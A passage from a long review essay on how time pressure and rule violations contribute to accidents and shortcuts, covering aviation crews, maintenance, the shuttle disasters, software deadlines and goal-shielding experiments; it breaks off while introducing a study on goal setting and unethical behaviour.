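In 1994 the NTSB, the American accident investigator, made a partial comparison between delays on accident flights and delays in ordinary traffic. It reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part, and could establish for 31 of them whether the flight was running late. Seventeen of those 31 flights (55 percent) were late. In ordinary traffic at the largest American airports, between 17 and 28 percent of flights left late and between 21 and 35 percent arrived late.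 The figures for ordinary traffic came from Decembers, when holiday crowds and bad weather make delays more common, so the comparison probably understates the difference.

The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of accident flights that were late runs from about 36 to 73 percent. The low end is still slightly above the highest figure for ordinary traffic. However, the NTSB counted an accident flight as late if it left late or fell behind in the air, while the ordinary figures count late departures and late arrivals separately. A combined figure for ordinary traffic would be higher than either.

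Something else, such as storms or mechanical faults, might have caused both the delays and the accidents. Weather contributed to similar shares of the accidents on late flights (7 of 17) and the other accidents (7 of 20), but the NTSB did not know what had caused the delays. It concluded only that the figures were "not inconsistent with" a link between time pressure and crew errors. That caution seems right, though these figures are better evidence than the voluntary reports.

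### Carrying on with the plan

Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, re-examined the same 37 accidents to see what kinds of decisions had gone wrong. Crews often kept to their original plan, such as landing, despite signs that conditions had made it unsafe. Researchers call this a *plan continuation error*, and pilots call it "press-on-itis" or "get-there-itis".

Orasanu and Martin proposed four possible reasons that crews continue when they should stop. Conditions may worsen so gradually that the crew never sees a single clear sign to stop. Crews may underestimate a risk they have survived before. Punctuality and fuel costs may conflict with safety. Crews under stress may not think through what will happen if they continue. Only the third reason, the conflict between goals, resembles trading safety for time.

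Two landings show how these contributors combine. Berman and Dismukes described both in a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, based on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents. At least nine of those accidents showed signs of the same bias. In 1999 an American Airlines crew approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm was reaching the airport. Reports of gusts, heavy rain and shifting wind came in one at a time. The crew changed runway, tried a shorter approach and then switched to an instrument landing. They forgot to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake, and the plane ran off the runway. Eleven people died.

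The next year a Southwest Airlines crew came in to Burbank, California, too high and too fast. Company procedure required a steady approach by 1,000 feet above the ground. At that height they were more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the intended rate. They landed despite automatic warnings to pull up, went through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station. The captain said afterwards he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast.

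In both cases, the decision to continue created some of the time pressure. A fast approach leaves less time for each remaining task, which makes it harder to notice that the approach is failing. Hurry may encourage a crew to continue, but continuing also creates more hurry. An investigator who finds that a crew was rushed in the last minute before a crash therefore cannot assume that they were rushed when they chose to continue.

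Berman and Dismukes also suggest that crews weigh a small chance of disaster against the certain delay, fuel use and inconvenience of giving up. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Each successful gamble then makes the next seem safer, and airlines can encourage this by presenting safety limits as guidelines. Berman and Dismukes think almost any experienced crew with the same information could have made similar decisions. Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, focuses more on the pilots themselves and examines how hazardous attitudes affect the bias.

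Berman and Dismukes propose that crews ask, before they get busy, what would show that their assumptions were wrong and whether they would find out in time. They also want airlines to turn the limits for a safe approach into firm rules. Orasanu and Martin point out that accident evidence is hard to interpret because a bad outcome makes a decision look like an error. Another crew might make the same choice in the same storm and land safely. To learn how often crews continue, researchers need to observe flights that did not crash.

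### Late aircraft and thunderstorms

In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar to track arrivals in the Dallas-Fort Worth area over about 60 hours on nine stormy days in 1997. They recorded nearly 2,000 encounters between aircraft and storms, and noted whether each aircraft flew through the storm or around it. In 908 of these encounters, the storm was heavy, meaning level 3 or above on a six-level scale. Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid such storms.

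| Encounters with heavy storms | Flew through |
|---|---|
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 (90%) |
| More than 25 km away | 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Following another aircraft within ten minutes | 344 of 610 (56%) |
| Not following another aircraft | 79 of 298 (27%) |
| Late, more than 25 km away | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Not late, more than 25 km away | 31 of 175 (18%) |

Late aircraft were about twice as likely as the others to fly through heavy storms more than 25 kilometres from the airport. Rhoda and Pawlak also give figures for all distances, 39 of 77 (51 percent) for late aircraft and 79 of 531 (15 percent) for the rest. These cannot be right, because subtracting them from the totals for heavy storms leaves 305 flights through storms in only 300 encounters. The comparison beyond 25 kilometres does not have this problem, and Rhoda and Pawlak report that it is significant at the 0.01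 level. However, it rests on 36 encounters with late aircraft, and many aircraft met the same storms, so the encounters were not fully independent.

The study counted an aircraft as late if it had been flying for at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled when it came within about 110 kilometres of the airport. One that left the gate an hour late and then flew at normal speed did not count. The extra time in the air, perhaps caused by earlier storm delays, had probably used extra fuel, and a pilot with less fuel has a reason to avoid a detour even if she does not care about the schedule. Late aircraft may also have arrived when the storms were more widespread, after dark or behind other traffic. Aircraft flew through storms more often after dark and when following others, and the comparison of late and punctual flights did not adjust for either.

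In their conference abstract *The Thunderstorm Penetration/Deviation Decision in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak described flying through storms as "quite possibly a rational choice". Near the airport, going round a storm meant a much longer route, more fuel and a later arrival, so the pilots may have accepted more risk to save time. But pilots near the airport are busier, look out of the window less and have more clutter on their radar, so some may not have realised how bad the storm was.

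Farther out, detours added very little distance on average, so flying through a storm saved little flying time. Yet this is where late aircraft did so twice as often. Perhaps the pilots overestimated how long a detour would take or feared losing their place in the queue to land. Lateness might also have made them more eager to arrive than the time saved would justify. Radar tracks cannot distinguish these possibilities.

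A later study found a smaller role for delay. *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors* (Lin and Balakrishnan, 2013) examined arrivals at Chicago O'Hare on eight stormy days in 2008. Lin and Balakrishnan built a statistical model to predict which flights would enter severe weather and scored how much each input helped. Storm coverage near the airport scored 22.7, while delay scored 5.5 in the air, 5.4 at take-off and 3.9 in leaving the gate. These scores measure usefulness for prediction, and splitting delay into three related measures may have lowered each one. Both studies are compatible with a modest effect of lateness, but the Chicago results give little support to a doubling.

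### Skipped steps in maintenance

Mechanics also work to departure times, and they must follow detailed written procedures. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 200 sources for the FAA on why mechanics do not always follow them. Investigations have attributed between 40.5 and 87 percent of maintenance-related events to failures to follow procedures, a wide range partly because the studies used different databases and covered different aircraft and years.

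Key and colleagues link time pressure to both errors and violations. It is among the conditions they most associate with memory lapses and missed defects, along with fatigue and the working environment. They also list it, with workload and staffing, as a cause of situational violations, in which a mechanic departs from a procedure because of the circumstances of a particular job. Most of the failures are unintentional, with deliberate violations making up an estimated 16 to 34 percent.

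The review gives as much attention to fatigue, confusing manuals, poor handovers between shifts and the habits of work crews as it does to time pressure. It does not rank time pressure above these other causes or estimate its separate effect. Its opening example is a 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas that killed five people after mechanics incorrectly reused or installed parts. Investigators cited fatigue, work scheduling and instructions that were not detailed enough.

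Hurry may have more effect through the habits it creates. Key and colleagues describe mechanics who keep unofficial "black books" of quicker methods. Managers officially expect them to follow every procedure, although everyone understands that this would cause delays. In the terms used earlier, following the rules puts the time ratio above 1. Supervisors tend to overlook the shortcuts while nothing goes wrong, so a quicker method can become routine, as the nurse's skipped hand rub did, and mechanics may use it even when they aren't rushed.

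### Challenger, Columbia and the drift of standards

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

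The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found heavy schedule pressure across the shuttle programme. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission concluded that the flight rate had stretched the system to its limit, with spare parts running short and less time to train crews. But it found no outside pressure to launch that day. It concluded that Thiokol reversed its advice against launching to accommodate a major customer, a commercial motive that need not involve a deadline.

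Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry. The investigators pointed to a specific deadline, 19 February 2004, when NASA had committed itself to launching Node 2, the part that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

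By late 2002, NASA's shuttle schedule had almost no slack. When foam came off during a launch that October and hit a booster, managers let the next mission fly before engineers had resolved the problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing that foam had struck at launch, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the target launch date for Node 2, a space station module, had influenced many decisions in the months before the flight and might have subtly affected how managers treated both foam strikes. Treating foam as a serious danger could have grounded the fleet and made NASA miss that date. The board did not show that any manager consciously reasoned this way.

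After years of studying the Challenger decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that haste does not explain it. Engineers had first seen damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design allowed for none. The shuttle came back safely, they found technical reasons to accept the damage, and the next, slightly worse case then looked normal too. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed. On her account, the managers were applying a standard that had drifted over several years rather than knowingly breaking a safety rule to save time.

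The commission found signs of this drift, observing that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they had got away with it before. NASA similarly came to treat foam loss as something to repair between flights. The original requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle, but photographs showed foam loss on more than 80 percent of the missions with usable pictures.

Events on the day before Challenger's launch also support Vaughan's account. NASA called off an attempt that morning because of trouble with a hatch and then strong crosswinds. People determined to launch whatever the risk would probably not have stopped for wind. Crosswinds had a fixed limit that everyone accepted, but the launch rules set no minimum temperature for the seals, so the engineers had to argue for one overnight.

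Gradual drift in standards explains the final decision better than haste does, but it does not explain why NASA kept settling its doubts in favour of flying. Redesigning the joint or stopping the foam loss would have meant months without launches, and the schedule made such a delay hard to accept. Schedule pressure could therefore have lowered the standards over several years, even if nobody felt rushed when making the final decision. The two accidents cannot show how far the standards would have slipped without that pressure, because both happened in a programme that was always behind schedule.

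## 1990 to 2017: rule-breaking as a trade between time and risk

Researchers once explained most unsafe acts as mistakes, such as misreading a dial, forgetting a step or misunderstanding the machine. The Chernobyl accident made this explanation hard to defend. According to *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016), seven human actions led directly to the accident, and five of them were deliberate violations of written rules. The paper also reports that violations played a considerable part in accidents to British railway staff between 1989 and 1992. A clearer display or a reminder won't stop someone who knowingly breaks a rule, so researchers began to ask what people gain by breaking rules.

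### Types of violation

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason classifies violations by what people gain from them. *Routine violations* are habitual corner-cutting, common where nobody punishes the violation or rewards compliance. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks that walkers make across a park when the official paths take too long. *Optimising violations* serve a goal other than the job, as when a bored ship's officer steers close to another vessel to show off his skill. *Necessary violations*, which Reason also calls situational, occur when people cannot do the job within the rules, as with the shunters whose couplings were too short.

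Hudson and colleagues list time pressure as a cause of situational violations, along with missing equipment, too few staff and lack of supervision. Situational violations can become routine, as the nurse's skipped hand rub did, so it may not be possible to tell how a violation started from its current type.

In a study published in 1998, the psychologist Rebecca Lawton surveyed British railway shunters about their rule violations. She compiled a list of violations, such as standing between vehicles while asking the driver to push them together, and matched them with possible reasons. These included time pressure and heavy workload, but also group norms, individual differences and the way the railway organised the work. The answers show that shunters saw lack of time as an explanation, but not that they would have obeyed the rules if they had had more time. Extra time would not fix a coupling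 that was too short, for example.

### Why a worker might check only when she is on schedule

Reason describes a violation as the result of weighing benefits against drawbacks. The benefits are immediate, while an accident or a dismissal seems remote and unlikely. A simple calculation shows how falling behind can make a violation seem worthwhile.

Suppose a mechanic gains $1,000 if she finishes a repair on time. A safety check takes a few minutes. When she is on schedule, doing the check lowers her chance of finishing on time by 3 percentage points, which costs her $30 on average. When she is running late, it lowers her chance by 60 percentage points, which costs her $600 on average. Skipping the check adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost $1,000,000, an average loss of $1,000. She would bear only a tenth of that loss, so skipping the check costs her $100 on average.

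| | On schedule | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to her of doing the check | $30 | $600 |
| Average cost to her of skipping it | $100 | $100 |
| Her choice | Check | Skip |
| Average accident cost of a skip, to everyone | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each time she skips the check, the expected damage is $1,000. Skipping it when she is running late gains her $600, so she and everyone else are together $400 worse off. She would do the check when running late if she bore more than 60 percent of the damage, or if a quicker check lowered her chance of finishing on time by less than 0.1.

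The mechanic knows the rule throughout, and she values money and safety the same way whether or not she is late. Explaining why she skips the check doesn't require assuming that her attention narrowed or that what she wants changed.

Experience is a poor guide to a risk this small. If each skipped check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 500 skips is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. Most mechanics who skipped 500 checks would therefore have no accident. Suppose one of them wonders whether the real risk is only 1 in 10,000. Her 500 uneventful skips are about 1.6 times as probable at the lower risk as at the higher one, so they should shift her opinion only slightly.

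But if she takes them as proof, the risk will seem to cost her $10 instead of $100. That is less than the $30 the check costs her when she is on schedule, so she will start to skip it on quiet days too. A shortcut that began under pressure can so continue after the pressure ends, much as NASA's repeated safe landings supported the normalisation of deviance.

### Drift towards the limit of safety

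The mechanic decides alone, but most dangerous work has several layers of protection, each managed by different people. Rasmussen drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to describe how a whole organisation can drift towards an accident (*Risk management in a dynamic society*, 1997).

Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space that has three limits. Beyond one the company fails financially, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random movements of gas molecules. Management demands efficiency, which pushes the work away from financial failure. Workers look for ways to save effort, which pushes it away from the workload limit. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safety.

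People may not notice how close they are to an accident. When a system has several defences, breaching one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. The risk of one person's shortcut therefore depends on shortcuts others have taken without her knowledge. In the mechanic's case, the 1 in 1,000 risk would rise if the inspector who follows her had also begun to skip checks.

Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 soon after leaving Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident's causes includes time pressure from operations managers, along with separate decisions about the ship's design, its passenger numbers, its transfer to Zeebrugge and the crew's working patterns. Reason adds that only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced operations. The captain assumed the doors were shut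 unless someone told him otherwise, and the company had refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem permanently, because they work only while they continue to counteract the demand for efficiency. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin. He preferred to make the limits of safe work visible and let people practise coping near them.

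Erik Hollnagel made a related argument in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle* (ETTO is short for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off"). People can rarely be as quick and as thorough as they would like, so they routinely give up some of one for the other. This usually works, and Hollnagel argued that the same kind of trade leads to both successes and failures.

Both ideas are easy to apply after an accident and hard to prove wrong. An investigator can nearly always find a shortcut and call it drift or a trade-off. If a busy factory has no accidents, a supporter of Rasmussen's model can say the factory's safety campaign must have offset the pressure.

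To test Rasmussen's model, researchers would have to measure the safety margin before anything went wrong. They could record what share of required checks mechanics complete at several depots, then raise output targets at some of those depots. The model predicts that the share will keep falling for months where targets rise, and that any gain from a safety campaign will fade once the campaign ends. If the share held steady without any new safety effort, that would count against the model.

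Hollnagel's idea would need a prediction about which steps people will drop as time runs short, and how many. They might, for example, first drop the checks that seldom find a fault. If people are only trading thoroughness for speed, they should become more thorough again when they get more time, whereas a slow drift away from thoroughness would be harder to reverse.

### Hidden shortcuts by software developers

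Software developers can often hide their shortcuts from the manager who sets the deadline. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the scientific society INFORMS, describes developers who were running late installing software in a new factory. They chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it had become less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

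The example comes from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), he analysed such choices with an *agency model*, which describes a person who relies on others but cannot fully observe what they do. In *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (2021), Basten, Müller and colleagues set the model out as a game between two developers who want to impress the same manager.

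Each developer receives a deadline, which is unrealistic (too short for good work) with probability *p*. If the deadline is realistic, she does good work. If not, she must either ask for more time or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. Neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.

A developer who asks for more time while her colleague delivers on schedule looks bad and suffers a career penalty, *C*. Poor software also harms the company's reputation, which penalizes both developers by *Q*₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and by *Q*₂ if both do. In the model, *C* is the largest of these penalties and *Q*₁ the smallest.

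Suppose a developer with an unrealistic deadline expects her colleague to ask for more time whenever he needs it. If she asks for more time, she looks bad only when his deadline is realistic. Her average penalty is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that his deadline is unrealistic and *C* is the penalty for looking bad. Her loss from a shortcut would be *Q*₁, so asking is at least as good for her when *p* is 1 − *Q*₁/*C* or higher. Shape of Code's *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) gives the same threshold.

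With *C* at 4 and *Q*₁ at 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 20 percent of deadlines are unrealistic, the average loss from asking for more time is 3.2 and the loss from the shortcut is 2, so she takes the shortcut. If 60 percent are unrealistic, the average loss from asking falls to 1.6, because her colleague is probably late as well.

Austin therefore concluded that tighter deadlines can eliminate shortcuts. Below the threshold, developers take a shortcut whenever a deadline is unrealistic, so looser deadlines mean fewer shortcuts. Above it, missed deadlines are so common that they carry little stigma, so developers can be honest instead of taking shortcuts. A manager who added enough slack to cut *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 could raise the share of deadlines met by shortcuts from zero to 40 percent, though more slack would lower it again. Austin recommended keeping deadlines separate from the estimates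 used for planning, so that managers could set tight deadlines without expecting developers to meet them.

The conclusion depends on what developers expect of each other. If a developer thinks her colleague will take shortcuts, asking for more time always makes her look bad, and she does better by taking shortcuts too, even above the threshold. Austin's prediction assumes that the pair will settle on honesty because it is better for both.

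The threshold formula also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to keep a developer's penalty for asking for more time at or below *Q*₁. Honesty would then be stable at any value of *p*, and the manager would not need to set unrealistic deadlines. But according to Shape of Code, developers might respond to this remedy by asking for more time whether or not they needed it, and managers probably could not estimate the penalties well enough to use the model.

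Basten and colleagues tested the prediction on German students who had taken a software development course. In the first experiment, 48 students each played 48 rounds and chose between high and low quality whenever their deadline was unrealistic. In the second, 124 students did short web-programming tasks over 11 rounds. Penalties reduced their pay, and the threshold was 0.5 in both experiments.

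| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Unrealistic deadlines met by a shortcut | Shortcuts as a share of all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

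In the programming experiment, students were less likely to respond to an unrealistic deadline with a shortcut when such deadlines were common. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure helps developers strive for quality. But a manager cares about the total number of shortcuts, which was highest when 90 percent of deadlines were unrealistic, because students faced far more such deadlines.

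The statistical support is also weaker than it appears, because the main tests counted every decision as independent although each student made many. When Basten and colleagues compared pairs of students instead, they found no significant trend in the programming experiment (p = 0.173). The first experiment gave better support in its second half, after students had practised and changed partners (p = 0.023). By then, students who faced unrealistic deadlines 90 percent of the time almost always chose high quality. This suggests that people can learn to be honest about delays when everyone is late, but it is poor support for using tight deadlines to encourage that honesty.

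### Shortcuts in simulated air traffic control

Beck, Scholer and Schmidt (2017), in *Workload, Risks, and Goal Framing as Antecedents of Shortcut Behaviors*, tested more directly whether people weigh time against risk. In their first experiment, 121 students at a Canadian university played eight 105-second rounds of a simple air traffic control game and earned money by landing aircraft. They could keep the aircraft on prescribed flight paths or send them through quicker "shortcut zones", where the chance of a near miss rose with time spent in them. A near miss cancelled the student's pay for that round.

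Beck and colleagues varied the risk, the workload and the way they described the students' duty. Sixty seconds in the shortcut zones carried a 7 percent chance of a near miss in low-risk rounds and a 93 percent chance in high-risk ones. In high-workload rounds, students had eight aircraft to land instead of four. The experimenters told half the students they were obliged to be efficient and the other half they were obliged to be safe, but paid both groups by the same rules.

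Risk had by far the largest effect. In high-risk rounds, students thought shortcuts much less worthwhile and took fewer of them (a correlation of −0.48). Individual students also tended to take more shortcuts in rounds where they expected them to be worthwhile. Workload was almost uncorrelated with the shortcuts students took (−0.04).

Beck and colleagues emphasise a narrower finding. When the risk was high, students obliged to be efficient thought shortcuts more worthwhile under a heavy workload than under a light one, but students obliged to be safe did not. Students who thought shortcuts worthwhile took more of them, so Beck and colleagues infer that workload indirectly increased shortcuts in the efficiency group. But the estimated increase is only about one second in the shortcut zones, compared with an average of 34 seconds per round.

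This is not strong evidence that time pressure has no effect, because the heavier workload raised students' ratings of time pressure by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The extra aircraft also raised the most a student could earn in a round from $0.24 to $2.24. Students could lose these earnings through a near miss, so they had more reason both to hurry and to be careful.

The second experiment tested how 144 students reacted to a near miss, which the experimenters announced after a randomly chosen round regardless of what the student had done. The workload was high throughout, so the experiment could not test its effect. The experimenters described landing the first four aircraft to some students as an opportunity to earn more, and to others as an obligation that would cost them money if they failed, although the sums were the same for both groups.

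After the near miss, both groups thought shortcuts less worthwhile, by similar amounts. In later rounds the obligation group regained much of its confidence in shortcuts, while the opportunity group regained very little. Beck and colleagues count this as support for their prediction, although the difference between the groups was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.084).

Some students took many more shortcuts than others. In both experiments, differences between students, rather than between rounds played by the same student, accounted for nearly half the variation.

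These results partly fit a trade between time and risk, because students took far fewer shortcuts when shortcuts became more dangerous. The effect of calling efficiency an obligation is harder to explain as a trade, since the wording didn't change the pay. Beck and colleagues attribute it partly to goal shielding, which would mean that the wording changed how much students cared about safety. The effect was too small and uncertain to show whether this is right.

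### Are violations sensible repairs of bad rules?

Catchpole (2013) argues in *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems* that violations, which managers often see as carelessness or negligence, more often come from well-intentioned staff trying to work efficiently in badly designed systems. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting*, a study of 23 consultant anaesthetists, gives this some support, since violations depended on the nature of the rule as well as on the anaesthetist and the situation. The Government of Alberta similarly warns in *When good workers ignore the rules* that blaming workers for deliberate violations may be too simplistic and hide the underlying causes.

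Reason provides evidence from industry. In a survey at a large British petrochemical plant, 56 percent of operators and 51 percent of managers used unofficial "black books", like those of the aircraft mechanics. Petrochemical workers said they ignored procedures partly because the job would not get done if they followed them to the letter. British train crews could disrupt the railway by obeying every rule. When the oil platform Piper Alpha caught fire in 1988, most of those who followed the instruction to gather in the accommodation block died, while divers who disobeyed it and climbed down towards the sea survived.

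Reason also reports that bad procedures lay behind nearly 70 percent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. Not all of those problems were violations, so the figure is weaker support than it seems. According to Hudson and colleagues, most procedure problems in American nuclear plants arose when people followed an incorrect procedure.

Hudson and colleagues studied 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea and found that people's opinions of the rules did not predict well who broke them, which suggests that bad rules were not the main cause of violations. Four other factors explained 64 percent of the differences in violations: expecting to have to bend the rules to get the work done, feeling able to do the job without them, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning.

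The survey is weaker evidence than this suggests against the view that some violations are sensible. The procedures were already good by industry standards, so differences in their quality may have been too small to matter. People who expect to bend the rules to get the work done may also expect this because the rules are unworkable, even if they don't call them bad. Reason defines this expectation as a person's own estimate of how likely he is to break the rules. If the survey measured it that way, it would naturally predict who broke them.

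Supervision and punishment explained only 20 percent of the differences, and adding them to the other four factors raised the total from 64 to 67 percent. This fits poorly with the idea of a time-risk trade, since people who weigh consequences should respond to penalties. But penalties that are rarely imposed would add little to the mechanic's $100.

Hudson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,656 drivers in which those who reported more violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and how much they drove. The tendency to make errors did not predict accidents. The link between violations and accidents is evidence against the idea that most violations are sensible ways around unworkable rules. But speeding is rarely a way around an unworkable rule, so the survey is weak evidence about shunters or nurses.

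Breaking a good rule can also make sense for the person who breaks it. The mechanic gains by skipping a worthwhile check, and she needs more time or a quicker check, not a rewritten rule. Extra time would not have helped the shunters with short couplings, who needed different equipment or a different rule. An organisation could find out which problem it has by temporarily relaxing the schedule and seeing whether the violations stop, though it would have to wait for habits formed in a hurry to fade.

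## 2002 to 2021: how pursuing one goal suppresses others

A mechanic who is running late may skip a check knowing what she is giving up, but she may also skip it because she has temporarily stopped thinking about safety. Goal shielding could cause this lapse. When people pursue a goal they are committed to, they find it harder to bring competing goals to mind. This is usually helpful, since people who kept thinking about their other plans would finish very little, but it may also suppress goals they need to remember.

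### Slower to recognise other goals

*Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reported six studies of goal shielding, in which pursuing one goal suppresses others. Asking people whether they had forgotten their other goals would have reminded them of those goals, so researchers measure reaction times instead. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) describes the method. A person sees either the name of one of her goals or a neutral word, then decides as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. If "study" suppresses her goal of exercising, she should take longer to recognise "exercise" after "study" than after the neutral word. People did respond more slowly to their other goals after seeing the name of one goal.

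The more committed people were to the first goal, the more they suppressed the others. People with a strong need for closure, meaning a dislike of leaving questions open, also suppressed other goals more. Roman (2018) reports in *Interpersonal Protection* that anxious people did too when they were pursuing an obligation. People suppressed a goal more if it served the same larger purpose as their current goal, and less if it would help them achieve the current one.

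If the same holds at work, a mechanic should keep a safety check in mind more easily when she thinks it will save her from redoing the repair than when she sees it only as a delay. Seeing the check as a duty may also help. *Internal security vs. external options*, a 2025 paper on unethical behaviour at work, reports that people are less likely to suppress goals they see as necessities than ones they see as aspirations.

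Shah and colleagues did not vary deadlines, so their studies do not show that hurry increases goal shielding. Slower recognition is also much milder than forgetting, and in a related pair of experiments the average delay was less than a tenth of a second. Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, had Dutch students memorise the names of fruits and animals, then told them to press the space bar whenever they recognised certain words, such as "peach", "melon" and "mango". They took an average of 698 milliseconds to recognise the other fruits and 668 to recognise the animals. In a second experiment, the averages were 890 and 811.

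Veling and van Knippenberg concluded that the students had suppressed the words most likely to interfere with their plan. The students who slowed down most on those words also tended to press the space bar faster, which suggests that the suppression helped them. This link fell just short of significance in the second experiment (p = 0.055). A delay of 30 or even 80 milliseconds in thinking of hand hygiene would not stop a nurse from cleaning her hands.

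Researchers also disagree about what causes the slowing. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) suggests that goals may work like memory, where recalling some items makes related items harder to recall. Veling and van Knippenberg argue that this cannot explain their results, because their students only read the words for their plan, and reading part of a list does not normally make the rest harder to recall.

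Suppressing a goal can also change which options people consider. In one of Köpetz's experiments, a subtle reminder of other goals led people to choose lunches that would leave time for those goals. In another, after a reminder of eating, people who were highly committed to eating took longer to recognise words about dieting and chose from as wide a range of foods as if they had no diet to think about. By analogy, a mechanic's concern for safety normally rules out some quick ways of finishing a repair. If she suppresses that concern, she may consider those shortcuts again.

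However, Köpetz also describes research in which people with good self-control thought of their more important goal when tempted. The urge to skip a hand rub might therefore make an experienced nurse think of infection. Whether it does may depend on how often she has resisted that urge before.

### Missing a signal in plain view

In *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, Goschke and Dreisbach (2008) tested whether people fail to act on a second goal when their current task becomes difficult. Forty students in Dresden watched arrows appear to the left of, to the right of, above or below the centre of a screen. Each arrow pointed left, right, up or down. Half the students pressed a key to report each arrow's direction and ignored its location, and the other half did the reverse.

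The students also had to remember to press the space bar instead when they saw a particular signal. In some blocks of trials, the signal was an arrow below the centre, pointing in any direction. In others, it was an arrow pointing down, in any position. Only six of the 204 trials in each block contained the signal. Each student did six blocks and so had 36 chances to remember the space bar.

Half the signals created a conflict between location and direction. Suppose a student is reporting direction and watching for arrows below the centre. An arrow there that points down creates no conflict, but if it points left, she has to keep its location from influencing her answer. The location should also remind her to press the space bar. Goschke and Dreisbach predicted that, in resolving the conflict, she would suppress the information she needed for this second task.

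Students missed more signals when location and direction conflicted (F(1, 38) = 18.19, p < 0.001). They also missed far more when the signal depended on the feature they were ignoring for their main task than when it depended on the feature they were reporting. Most importantly for the theory, conflict increased misses more when the signal depended on the ignored feature (p of about 0.02).

Goschke and Dreisbach use this last result to reject two simpler explanations. Conflict makes the main task harder, which might leave less attention for everything else. Or an arrow that points down from below the centre might be a better reminder, because both its features suggest "down". If either explanation were right, the harm would be about the same whichever feature the students were watching for.

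The finding that conflict led to more misses overall is better supported than the explanation for it, which is well argued but not conclusive. Students missed relatively few signals that depended on the feature they were reporting, so conflict had less room to add to those misses. Each student also saw only nine signals of each kind.

The misses resemble a forgotten safety step. The students knew the instruction, had agreed to follow it and gained nothing by ignoring it. They kept doing their main task, making errors on fewer than 2 percent of ordinary trials on average. They also still remembered the instruction, because they slowed down when an arrow nearly matched the signal, apparently to check whether it was the signal.

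Attention narrowing would explain a missed hand rub as the nurse's failure to notice the dispenser, whereas under goal shielding she may see it without being reminded to clean her hands. The Dresden students must have seen the arrows they failed to recognise as signals, because they answered the main question about them. The difference matters for prevention, because a brighter dispenser might help a nurse who has not seen it, but one who has may need a reminder of its purpose, such as a note on the bed that the patient is vulnerable to infection.

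The experiment does not fully distinguish between the two accounts, though. Goschke and Dreisbach suggest that conflict may have made students watch less for the signal, which is close to attention narrowing, or suppressed their memory of what the signal meant, or both. A student could also see an arrow clearly enough to report its direction while barely registering where it was.

Reaction times and missed signals are evidence that a goal can fail to come to mind, which would make the nurse's omission an error. They do not measure how much people care about a goal once they remember it, so these results do not show that goal shielding works by changing what people want.

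### Demanding targets and false reports

A person who remembers a rule may still break it to reach a target. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 American undergraduates seven one-minute rounds in which to make as many words as they could from seven letters. One group was told to do their best. A second group had a target of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had managed. A third had the same target and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

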